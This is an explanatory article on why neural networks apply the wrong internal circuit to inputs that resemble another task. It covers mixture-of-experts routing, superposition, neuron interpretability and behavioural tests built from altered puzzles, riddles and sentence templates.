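# When neural networks use the wrong internal circuit on similar-looking inputs

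## What it means for a network to use the wrong circuit

Some language models wrongly rank 9.8 below 9.11. In one such model, researchers found that neurons associated with Bible verses were active during the mistake. In Bible verse numbering, 9:8 does come before 9:11.

In the wrong-circuit explanation, an error like this occurs because the input resembles the inputs of another task, so components serving that task drive the output. The pair of numbers would then be a look-alike input, which looks typical of one task or category but calls for another. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the parts of a trained neural network to work out how it computes its answers. The wrong answer alone cannot confirm the explanation, since several other internal faults would produce the same answer.

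### The parts of a network

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes a score, called a logit, that measures how well the token would continue the text. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token of the text into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) describes each layer as making two additions to this vector. First, attention heads move information from some positions in the text to others and add the result to the vector. Then a feed-forward block, made up of neurons, works on each position separately. Each neuron adds a fixed vector v with a strength m that depends on the input, so the block's output is the sum of m·v over all its neurons. The model computes the logits from the vector after the last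 layer. CodeLlama-7b, one of the seven models in the study, has 1,024 attention heads and 131,072 neurons.

Because contributions add up, components can have opposing effects on the same input. For example, one head may raise the logit of the right token while a group of neurons raises the logit of a wrong one.

A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that represents a recognisable property of the input, such as "this is a date". A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by removing it to see whether performance drops (necessity) and by running it alone to see whether the behaviour remains (sufficiency).

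A well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a bone to", the next word should be "Ann". *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the circuit works: "name mover" heads copy a name from earlier in the text to the output, and "inhibition" heads steer them away from the name that occurs twice. The published version has 26 heads.

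GPT-2 is a dense network, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every input. Nothing in a dense network switches a whole circuit on or off. The input affects what each head and neuron adds and how much, so the network can use a circuit to a greater or lesser degree.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward block of a layer with many parallel ones, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give the standard form. Let x be the vector of one token as it enters the layer. A small component, the router, multiplies x by a learned matrix W and so obtains one score for each expert:

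s = Wx

(Their version also adds a constant to each score.) The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores. This set, S, is the token's route at that layer. A softmax over the scores of the selected experts turns them into positive weights that sum to one:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), with i and j in S

The output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

h = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with i in S

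If k were 2 and the selected experts had scores of 3 and 2, their weights would be about 0.73 and 0.27. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 48 such layers. Each layer has 128 experts and runs 8 of them for a given token, so the model uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token. A single layer can route a token to its 8 experts in about 1.4 trillion ways.

An expert outside the route contributes nothing to that layer's output, so a researcher can see part of the network's selection by recording the route. A route is different from a circuit, though, because the attention heads run whatever the route, and a circuit may include heads together with experts from several layers. Any specialisation among the experts arises in training, since nobody assigns them subjects.

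### A causal definition

A network makes a wrong-circuit error when components that normally serve another task contribute to the wrong output, and reducing their contribution corrects that output. Researchers can reduce a component's contribution by ablating it, for instance by setting its output to zero, or by activation patching, which replaces its activation with the value from another run.

Both halves of the definition are harder to satisfy than they look. Showing that a component "normally serves another task" requires showing that the other task depends on it more than the task at hand does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this property, called specificity, on six tasks and five models. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy only slightly more than ablating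 other tasks' circuits did, by 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied from example to example. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the typical example's circuit. So a claim that a block belongs to another task is weak without further evidence, and a claim about particular neurons may hold for only a few inputs.

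Almost any damage to a network changes some of its answers, and when only two answers are possible, changing a wrong answer always corrects it. A fair test therefore compares ablating the circuit with ablating the same number and kind of components chosen at random, as Li and Subramani did when they measured necessity. It should also check that the network's correct answers stay correct.

Existing studies often meet only one half of the definition. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, gave models puzzles that need many reasoning steps and looked for attention heads whose removal lowered the probability of the model's wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a parity puzzle told in words, removing just one of the most influential heads raised the probability of the correct token by about 0.6 on average. Predictions that were already correct mostly stayed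 correct. This is strong evidence that the heads caused the errors, but it doesn't show that they serve some other task. Since the same few heads caused errors across several puzzles, they may be a general source of interference.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct examples that paired products with their producers. One example, a North Korean missile paired with North Korea, also fitted the task of naming a product's country. When asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". The heads that represent the country task were more active on such ambiguous prompts than on unambiguous ones. These heads have a known connection to another task, but the evidence linking them to the error is a correlation, which Yang and colleagues call initial.

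### Three rival explanations

Three other faults could produce the same wrong answer. The right circuit may have been active but too weak to decide the output (weak activation). It may have run with the wrong values in its components (wrong state). Or the network may have no component suited to the input (missing circuit). Each fault should produce a different result when a researcher intervenes.

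| Explanation | Intervention that should correct the answer | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong circuit | Reducing the components that serve another task | Reducing them does no more than reducing random components |
| Weak activation | Amplifying the right circuit | The right circuit is as active as in successful runs |
| Wrong state | Giving the right circuit's components the values they take in successful runs | The components already have those values |
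| Missing circuit | None, short of further training | Some ablation, amplification or change of route reliably corrects the answer |

Yang and colleagues supply the main evidence for weak activation. They identified attention heads whose output, translated into words, names the task, such as "opposite" for a prompt that asks for antonyms. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly. The researchers then replaced the heads' activations on failed prompts with a scaled-up average from successful prompts, which corrected some of the failures. Using an average matters because a value from one successful run might carry the answer itself into the failed run, and the correction would then not be evidence of weak activation.

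However, fixing an error by amplifying the right circuit doesn't prove that the circuit was too weak, because a strong enough circuit will also override a wrong one. Rai and colleagues multiplied the contributions of the most reliable components in models that failed to close nested parentheses, and accuracy in some models rose from 0% to about 100%. They interpret the failures as faulty mechanisms overshadowing sound ones, which is closer to the wrong-circuit explanation than to weak activation. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher has to remove the suspected competitor while leaving the right circuit at its original strength. If the model then answers correctly, weak activation was at most part of the problem. The two faults can also occur together, as they seem to on Yang and colleagues' ambiguous prompts, where the heads for the intended task were also weaker.

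The best example of wrong state is the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small. Zhang and colleagues found that the published circuit gave the right name on most prompts where the full model gave the wrong one, so something outside the circuit must have been causing the errors. They added heads until the enlarged circuit reproduced 137 further errors. They then patched only the altered signal from the inhibition heads to the name movers into the original circuit, which made the same mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts. The name movers were still copying a name as usual, but the signal they received was wrong. The object in the sentence was partly responsible. When the researchers replaced information about the original object with information from a prompt about a "snack", the right name returned on 107 prompts. The patching does not show whether the heads that carried this information normally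 serve another task.

Whether an error counts as a wrong state or a wrong circuit also depends on the size of the components being studied. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) starts from the finding that different tasks reuse the same heads, and points out that the task may change which facts a shared head responds to and how its output affects later components. Yang and colleagues describe a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that produces words for "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital and words for "companies" when it asks for a producer. If this head produced "cities" on a question about a producer, an analysis of heads would find the right component in the wrong state, while an analysis of features would find the wrong feature driving the output. Both descriptions could be true, so researchers have to state which level their claim is about.

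A missing circuit is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires showing that nothing inside the existing network would help, and no one can try everything. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026), a theoretical paper, explains why the fault is easy to misread in an MoE model. The router has to select k experts even when none of them suits the input, and the record of its choice looks the same as when a better expert was available. Trying other routes can tell the two situations apart. Yoon and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and ran alternative routes with the same number of experts. On difficult tokens, they regularly found a route that gave a higher probability to the next token of a correct solution, so at least some of those failures occurred even though the model had suitable experts.

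A researcher may also wrongly conclude that a network used the wrong circuit because the known circuit for the task was inactive on some input. The network may have a second circuit that works well on inputs of that sort. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of circuits, where the two circuits in each pair were found on different variants of the same task. The circuits worked on each other's inputs in only 43 pairs.

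### Random mistakes and shortcuts

Some errors have no particular cause of this kind. A poorly trained network may be close to guessing, and Mars explicitly leaves such errors out of the theory. Random mistakes should be spread over many types and should not depend on what an input resembles. The puzzle errors that Li and colleagues studied were clustered instead, with 78.6% of those in the 50-step version of the parity puzzle coming from recalling the wrong name. Such clustering suggests a common cause, though it does not show which of the four. Near-ties between two answers complicate matters further, because a small disturbance can change which one the network gives. When Zhang and colleagues added randomly chosen heads to the name-copying circuit, the share of the model's errors it reproduced typically rose from 14% to 29%, compared with 75% when they added the heads they had selected.

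A shortcut is a rule that relies on a superficial cue, works on the training data and fails elsewhere. The components that carry it out help the network do the current task on ordinary inputs, so removing them should lower accuracy on those inputs. Removing a wrong circuit should have little effect on those inputs but lower accuracy on the task that circuit normally performs.

Whether an error counts as a shortcut or a wrong circuit depends on where one draws the boundary between tasks. Rai and colleagues divided their parentheses problem into four sub-tasks, closing one, two, three or four parentheses. In CodeLlama-7b, 34 attention heads reached 70% accuracy on at least one sub-task, and 27 of them did so on only one. If a head that is good at closing three parentheses promotes closing three where the code needs four, it would be a shortcut when the sub-tasks are treated as one task, or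 a wrong circuit from a neighbouring task when they are treated as separate.

A network can also take a shortcut when it selects a circuit. Mars gives the hypothetical example of a question about how a net copes with a sudden increase in load. Words such as "net" and "load" might lead a router to select experts that handle computer networks, even if the question was about another kind of net. The router would be relying on a superficial cue, though the experts would still be sound at their own work, so the error would be both a shortcut and a use of the wrong circuit. Mars did not test this example on a model.

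## Theories of why resemblance would activate the wrong circuit

Mars first described "transitive expert error" in people, and argues that mixture-of-experts (MoE) models can make the same kind of mistake. Someone trained in one field can do worse than a beginner on a problem that looks familiar but works differently underneath, because the beginner is cautious while the specialist applies methods that have always succeeded. Mars's main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts with a background in physics priced derivatives using the mathematics of heat flow, but traders, unlike particles, change their behaviour in response to a pricing model.

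### Selection by surface similarity

A router scores experts from a token's vector, and words that appear in similar texts tend to have similar vectors. Mars also cites earlier findings that transformer vectors lie within a narrow cone, so the angles between inputs with different meanings are smaller. The vectors for a question about the load on a fishing net could therefore be close to those for questions about computer networks, and the router could choose a computing expert. That expert would process the load as network traffic and the net as a graph of connections. Such continuations are common in computing text, so the answer would be fluent and the model would give it a high probability despite the mistake.

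In that case the model has a suitable expert but the router selects another, which is a wrong-circuit error. Mars's example of a missing circuit is a question about why an online marketplace becomes more valuable as more people join. A router might select an expert in network protocols or one in graph theory, but neither covers how buyers and sellers behave.

The way the router calculates weights helps explain why the output would look much the same in both cases. The selected experts' weights depend only on the differences between their scores, so scores of −3 and −4 give the same weights as 3 and 2. An expert that matches the input badly still contributes at full strength if the others match it worse. A researcher could look at the raw scores instead. Mars suggests that low scores for every expert may mean that none is suitable, but notes that low similarity is not enough by itself, because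 an input on the border between two fields can have ambiguous scores even when a suitable expert exists.

Mars extends the argument to dense models, where "structural similarity activates wrong circuits without explicit routing decisions". This claim is a conjecture, because the paper later lists whether dense models fail in this way as an open question. The paper reports no new experiments.

This theory assumes that experts specialise in subjects such as computing, which researchers would need to check against routing records. It also assumes that a single expert handles a whole question, but a real router selects a new set of experts for every token at every layer, so one poor selection may have little effect on the answer. Researchers could test the theory by checking whether confident errors are concentrated where two fields share vocabulary but differ in how things work.

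### A numerical example

Let v measure how much networking vocabulary an input contains, and c how much its context concerns fishing. Suppose a network has one detector for each subject, with these scores:

computing = v − 0.3c

fishing = 0.2v + c

Fishing context slightly suppresses the computing detector. Networking vocabulary slightly raises the fishing detector's score, since nets and loads come up in fishing too. The table gives the scores for two inputs with the same vocabulary and only slightly different contexts.

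| v | c | Computing | Fishing | Expert that a one-expert router selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.68 | Computing |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.78 | Fishing |

The scores are equal when c is about 0.55. Below that point, a router that selects one expert runs only the computing expert, even when the fishing expert's score is nearly as high. Above it, the router runs only the fishing expert.

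A dense layer blends the detectors' outputs. If each detector is a neuron that adds a fixed vector, a for computing and b for fishing, the layer adds 0.75a + 0.68b for one input and 0.72a + 0.78b for the other. These sums are almost the same, and later layers receive both signals for both inputs. The final answer can still change abruptly. Suppose a raises the logit of "bandwidth" and b raises the logit of "mesh", each by 1 per unit. Between those two words, the probability of "bandwidth" falls only from 51.7% to 48.5%, but a model that always outputs the most likely word would switch from "bandwidth" to "mesh".

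Models that run several experts per token fall between these extremes. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the abrupt change happens at the cutoff between the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts. Since the weights sum to one, the eighth-ranked expert can have at most an eighth of the total weight. Resemblance would have to displace several experts in one layer, or experts in many layers, to change an answer through routing alone.

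The example also shows that the same error can fit more than one of the rival explanations. At c = 0.5, either silencing the computing detector or amplifying the fishing detector by 11% corrects the answer. If the text warranted a c of 0.6 but an earlier component supplied 0.5, the cause would be a wrong state upstream.

### Interference between overlapping features

The weights chosen for the example above make the detectors respond to each other's inputs. Superposition is one theory of how such overlap could arise in a trained network. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions. These features interfere with each other. If feature i has direction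 Wᵢ and is active with strength x, a component that reads feature j also picks up x(Wⱼ·Wᵢ), as though feature j were slightly active.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned constant for each feature. When each of five features was present on only 10% of inputs, a network with two dimensions arranged their directions as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. ReLU removes the negative interference, and setting b to −0.31 cancels the positive interference, so a single active feature causes no false readings, although its own reading falls to 0.69.

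If both neighbours of an absent feature are fully active, however, their readings fall to zero while the absent feature's reading is 0.31. The network would then act on the absent feature and miss the two that are present.

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions. If 20 features are active at strength 1, each adds about 0.1, with a random sign, to the reading of an absent feature. These contributions partly cancel, so their sum is typically √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45. The sum would exceed 1, the strength of an active feature, about 1.3% of the time, so roughly 13 of 1,000 absent features would appear fully active. In 4,096 dimensions, the sum is typically only 0.07 and would practically never exceed 1.

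Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea of superposition from features to circuits and described how to compress many small networks into one large network. How many fit depends on their total number of parameters. Interference is a serious constraint because each layer passes its errors to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrected the original calculations, under which errors grew too much over several layers, and changed the construction to control those errors. An earlier framework from Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, addressed the same problem by adding error-correcting layers.

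These are designs for networks, and it is less clear whether training produces anything like them. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected framework with weights set by hand. The framework worked, but only within limits that left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a trained toy network that appears to have learned to compute in superposition, which earlier toy networks had almost never done.

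Even if large models do work this way, random interference does not explain errors that follow resemblance well. The directions are random with respect to meaning, so a question about fishing would be as likely to activate a feature for Bible verses as one for computer networks. Because the directions are fixed after training, the same input would produce the same error each time, but rewording the question would change the active features and therefore the interference. An error caused by resemblance should instead persist after rewording as long as the misleading cue remains.

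For resemblance to activate the wrong circuit, feature directions must be systematically aligned. Suppose four features of networking vocabulary are active, and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the feature for computing. Their contributions have the same sign, so they add up to 1.2. Four random features in 100 dimensions would typically contribute about 0.2 in total. Widening the network shrinks the random contribution but need not affect the aligned one. Alignment also doesn't depend on a shortage of dimensions. A network may give related things similar directions because what it learns about one then helps it with the other.

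This arithmetic assumes that the effect of combining directions can be predicted from their separate effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found pairs of vectors that violate this assumption. Each vector steered a language model towards its own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so the result does not show that ordinary inputs combine this way. But it does mean that a researcher can't infer which task a network will perform just by adding up its active features.

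### How far neurons mix unrelated concepts

Superposition became the standard account partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but re-examination found no later neuron that read that combination.

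Cammarata also estimated how often neurons mix concepts in Qwen3-32B, a dense language model. The estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the figures as preliminary, since they depend on how one counts weak activations and defines a single job.

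If the estimates are roughly right, they weaken the case for random interference and strengthen the case for resemblance. Cammarata's alternative, "recursive generalization", is that a neuron comes to respond to things related to those it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In the image models, a smaller network had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. A look-alike input might activate a neuron with such a broad range of related triggers by mistake. Cammarata did not test whether these neurons cause errors, so this is an inference from how they develop.

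In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with a neuron serving unrelated facts on different occasions. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two facts have only that word in common, and adding it is correct for both. A neuron shared by two tasks therefore does not necessarily cause confusion between them.

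Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is further evidence against stray interference as a common cause of factual errors, since one falsely active neuron would seldom be enough. A misleading cue, however, could push many related neurons in the same direction.

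Other work supports the use of neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in its expert neurons, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one far more important than the rest, though some served unrelated functions. Using written descriptions of the neurons, passages that activated them could be distinguished from random text with 95% accuracy. A harder and more relevant test would use text that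 resembles a neuron's usual triggers but requires different processing.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a similar concern, asking which texts Goodfire had used and calling for tests on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Look-alike inputs are unusual too, so a neuron's behaviour on typical text may be a poor guide to them.

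The evidence about experts has a more specific weakness. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined 23 open models and found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on tokens that the router sent to them. In two MoE models, grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's sorting did. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting, and they would not have that advantage on a misrouted token. The result may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, whose routing depends much less on which token is present.

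Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the vector that passes between layers, where there is more need to save space, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much noise. The router computes its scores from that vector, so if Linsefors is right, interference could disturb the selection of experts even in a model whose neurons each had one clear function.

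### Why training can leave such errors in place

Training rewards a network for using any cue that usually identifies the task. Language models are usually trained with a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability they give the right answer. Suppose 98% of inputs with networking vocabulary concern computing. A network that used only the vocabulary would do best by giving computing a probability of 98%, for an average loss of 0.098. Using the context as well could reduce that loss to zero. If only one in 10,000 of these inputs concerned something else, using the context would reduce the loss by at most about 0.001.

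Training does push against such errors. In the 98% case, the rare look-alikes account for about four fifths of the remaining loss, because confident mistakes are penalized so heavily. But the improvement from detecting the context has to outweigh whatever the network gives up elsewhere to do so, and it may not when only one input in 10,000 is a look-alike.

The networks of Elhage and colleagues can store two features in one dimension by giving them opposite directions. This works well when one feature is present at a time but fails when both are, so it suits features that rarely occur together. A look-alike input contains both. If a network stored networking vocabulary and fishing context this way, the input with v = 0.9 and c = 0.5 would become the single number 0.4. The network would recover a vocabulary reading of 0.4 and a context reading of zero. The computing detector would then score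 0.4 and the fishing detector 0.08. Raising c to 0.6, which was enough to correct the answer before, would no longer help.

A trained network may also contain harmful connections that training had no reason to remove. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference weights as connections between interpretable components that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. These connections can be strong even between components that never interact on ordinary text. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens because the features they joined were never active together. An input that looks like one task but requires another might activate both features, and interference could then cause errors specifically on look-alike inputs. No one has yet shown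 that this happens.

Later training on human ratings may not help much. Mars argues that raters who know only one of the two fields cannot recognise a misapplied method and tend to reward answers that sound authoritative. Ordinary training also gives a router no information about how the experts it left out would have performed. Mars proposes training on contrasting pairs, such as neural networks in neuroscience and neural networks in machine learning, so that the two have clearly different vectors despite their shared name. It is unresolved whether larger models need such training less. Mars expects greater skill within a field to make the errors more convincing, but says better estimates of uncertainty could make them rarer.

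## Tests that keep an input's appearance and change what it asks

If resemblance causes errors, a model should do worse on a problem that looks like a familiar one than on an equally hard problem that doesn't. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network. They take an input the model handles well, change the task while keeping the wording or appearance almost the same, and check whether the model still gives the old answer. The best tests add a control that poses the same task as the altered input but looks different. If a model solves the control but fails the look-alike, it can do the task, so something about the resemblance must be causing the failure. Tests of whether models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful use the same design.

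### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether a sentence's grammatical pattern can mislead a model. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. If most training questions with this pattern concern geography, a model may learn to treat the pattern itself as a sign of geography. In the researchers' illustration, such a model would reply "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?", which has no answer. They report that a model did reply "France" to the nonsensical question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

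Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples so that they could control what the models learned. They built the examples from pairs of related names and terms in Wikipedia, covering places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of relation, such as a place and its country, had its own template, and the wording gave no hint of the subject. The model had to complete the sentence, for instance by adding "France" to the end of a sentence about Paris.

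The researchers then tested five versions of each template, first on the type of pair it appeared with in training and then on pairs from another subject area. The table shows the accuracy of the smallest model (1 billion parameters).

| Version | Example, following the name of a place | Usual subject area | Another area's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
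| Synonym | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Antonym | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Disfluent | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Paraphrase | The same meaning in a different sentence pattern | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Larger models did no better. With the exact wording, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.51 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.94 to 0.40 in the 13-billion-parameter one.

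Some of the wrong answers look like answers to the question that usually accompanied the template in training. When the 7-billion-parameter model received "Catalonia" in a template that training had paired with questions about what kind of thing something is, it answered "province" instead of "Spain". For Tarn-et-Garonne, a French department, it answered "river". The wrong-circuit explanation predicts errors like these, but the published sample is small and some of its answers fit neither task. For example, the model produced "days of its passage" for Massachusetts in the template for continents.

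It is also debatable whether "province" is a mistake. The wording was neutral, so the template was the main sign of which relation was wanted, and training had rewarded the model for using it. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can make a sentence's form determine which task the model performs, but it is weaker evidence that form overrides meaning. Nonsense words in the same grammatical pattern reduced accuracy to 0.24 even in the usual subject area, so the parts of speech alone were not enough to produce the right answers reliably. The antonym example in the table hardly changes the meaning, since something that lacks a detachment is attached, although other antonym versions did reverse the meaning.

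Shaib and colleagues next tested models they had not trained, using templates from FlanV2, a collection of instructions for training language models. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy on the synonym versions was 0.69 for templates counted as familiar and 0.36 for the others. The researchers counted a template as familiar for a given tweet if the model had answered the exact version correctly. A model is likely to do worse on rewordings of prompts it has already failed, whatever the cause, so part of this gap comes from how they defined familiarity. They also do not know whether GPT-4o was trained on these data.

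Llama-4-Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, gave mixed results. On the tweets, its accuracy was 0.33 for both groups of synonym versions, but fell from 0.67 to 0.22 on the antonym versions. These scores are all multiples of one ninth or one sixth, which suggests that they were computed from very few prompts. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model scored about the same with both groups of templates.

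A model might also answer "France" because it has memorised that Paris goes with France. It would then give that answer to almost any sentence containing "Paris", including nonsense, so its reply to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" doesn't show whether it relied on the template or the memorised pair. Changing the template can distinguish the two, because a model that only recalls the pair should do equally well with every template, while one that relies on the template should do worse with an unfamiliar one. The fine-tuned OLMo-2 models did much worse with unfamiliar templates, so recall alone does not explain their results. Shaib and colleagues interpret Llama-4-Maverick's steady scores on the second task as recall.

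### Altered puzzles

Famous puzzles are useful for these tests because models have probably seen them and their solutions many times. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language set of 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The people altering the problems had to change as few words as possible while making the original solution method useless.

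In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivially easy and called the results "unpuzzles". One original describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They cannot, because the three counts leave different remainders when divided by 3, and every meeting lowers each remainder by one (with 0 becoming 2), so the remainders always differ. A single colour would require two counts of zero, which have the same remainder. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

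Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues did the same with 30 riddles in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026). In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that selected models gave in the three studies.

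| Test | Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoR-Bench, text | OpenAI o1 | 86 | 30 |
| RoR-Bench, text | DeepSeek-R1 | 86 | 23 |
| Unpuzzles | OpenAI o1 | 87 | 60 |
| Unpuzzles | DeepSeek-R1 | 88 | 60 |
| Unpuzzles | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 63 |
| Unpuzzles | OpenAI o3 | 88 | 74 |
| Riddles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 98 | 35 |
| Riddles | GPT-5.4 | 86 | 43 |
| Riddles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 86 |

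The nine models that Fascendini and colleagues tested averaged 84.9% accuracy on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. Average accuracy for 100 people rose from 50.5% to 80.5%, so the altered riddles were not simply unclear.

Malek and colleagues found assumptions and steps carried over from the original puzzles in 32 of o1's roughly 39 wrong answers to the unpuzzles, and 22 of those 32 were nearly the original solution. Scoring only final answers would miss some of this carryover. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 used the argument about remainders, found that it no longer ruled out a single colour, and correctly answered "yes" without mentioning that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

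Fascendini and colleagues found that 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. This figure is less informative than it seems, because reading these riddles literally usually gives the right answer and leaves few other ways to go wrong. Their memorisation test, which is more informative, gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Memorisation did not make the error inevitable, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, but Claude scored 35% on the altered ones and Gemini scored 86%.

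### Typos, lack of ability and reasoning

A model might treat an alteration as the user's mistake and solve the original problem instead. To check this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. Accuracy on the altered problems rose from 30% to 41% for o1 and from 23% to 26% for DeepSeek-R1. The average accuracy gap between original and altered problems shrank only from about 52 percentage points to 47, so correcting supposed mistakes explains a small part of the failures.

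Another possibility is that the altered problems are hard in themselves. In RoR-Bench, 32 of the altered text problems have no solution, and none of the leading models that Yan and colleagues compared recognised more than 14% of these without help. But o1 would still have scored only about 34% if the unsolvable problems were excluded. Adding the instruction about literal wording and an example of another unsolvable problem raised GPT-4.5's score on the unsolvable ones from 13% to 58%. The model may therefore have already been able to recognise such problems, though the example might also have made it more likely to call any problem unsolvable.

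Malek and colleagues used a better control, rewriting 64 unpuzzles with the same logic in a different setting. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team when they meet a rival. All nine models did better on the new versions, by between 5 and 19 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 52%, and o1's from 50% to 59%. Some of the original failures must therefore have come from resemblance to the wording of a famous puzzle. But o1 still failed 41% of the new versions, so this resemblance doesn't account for every error.

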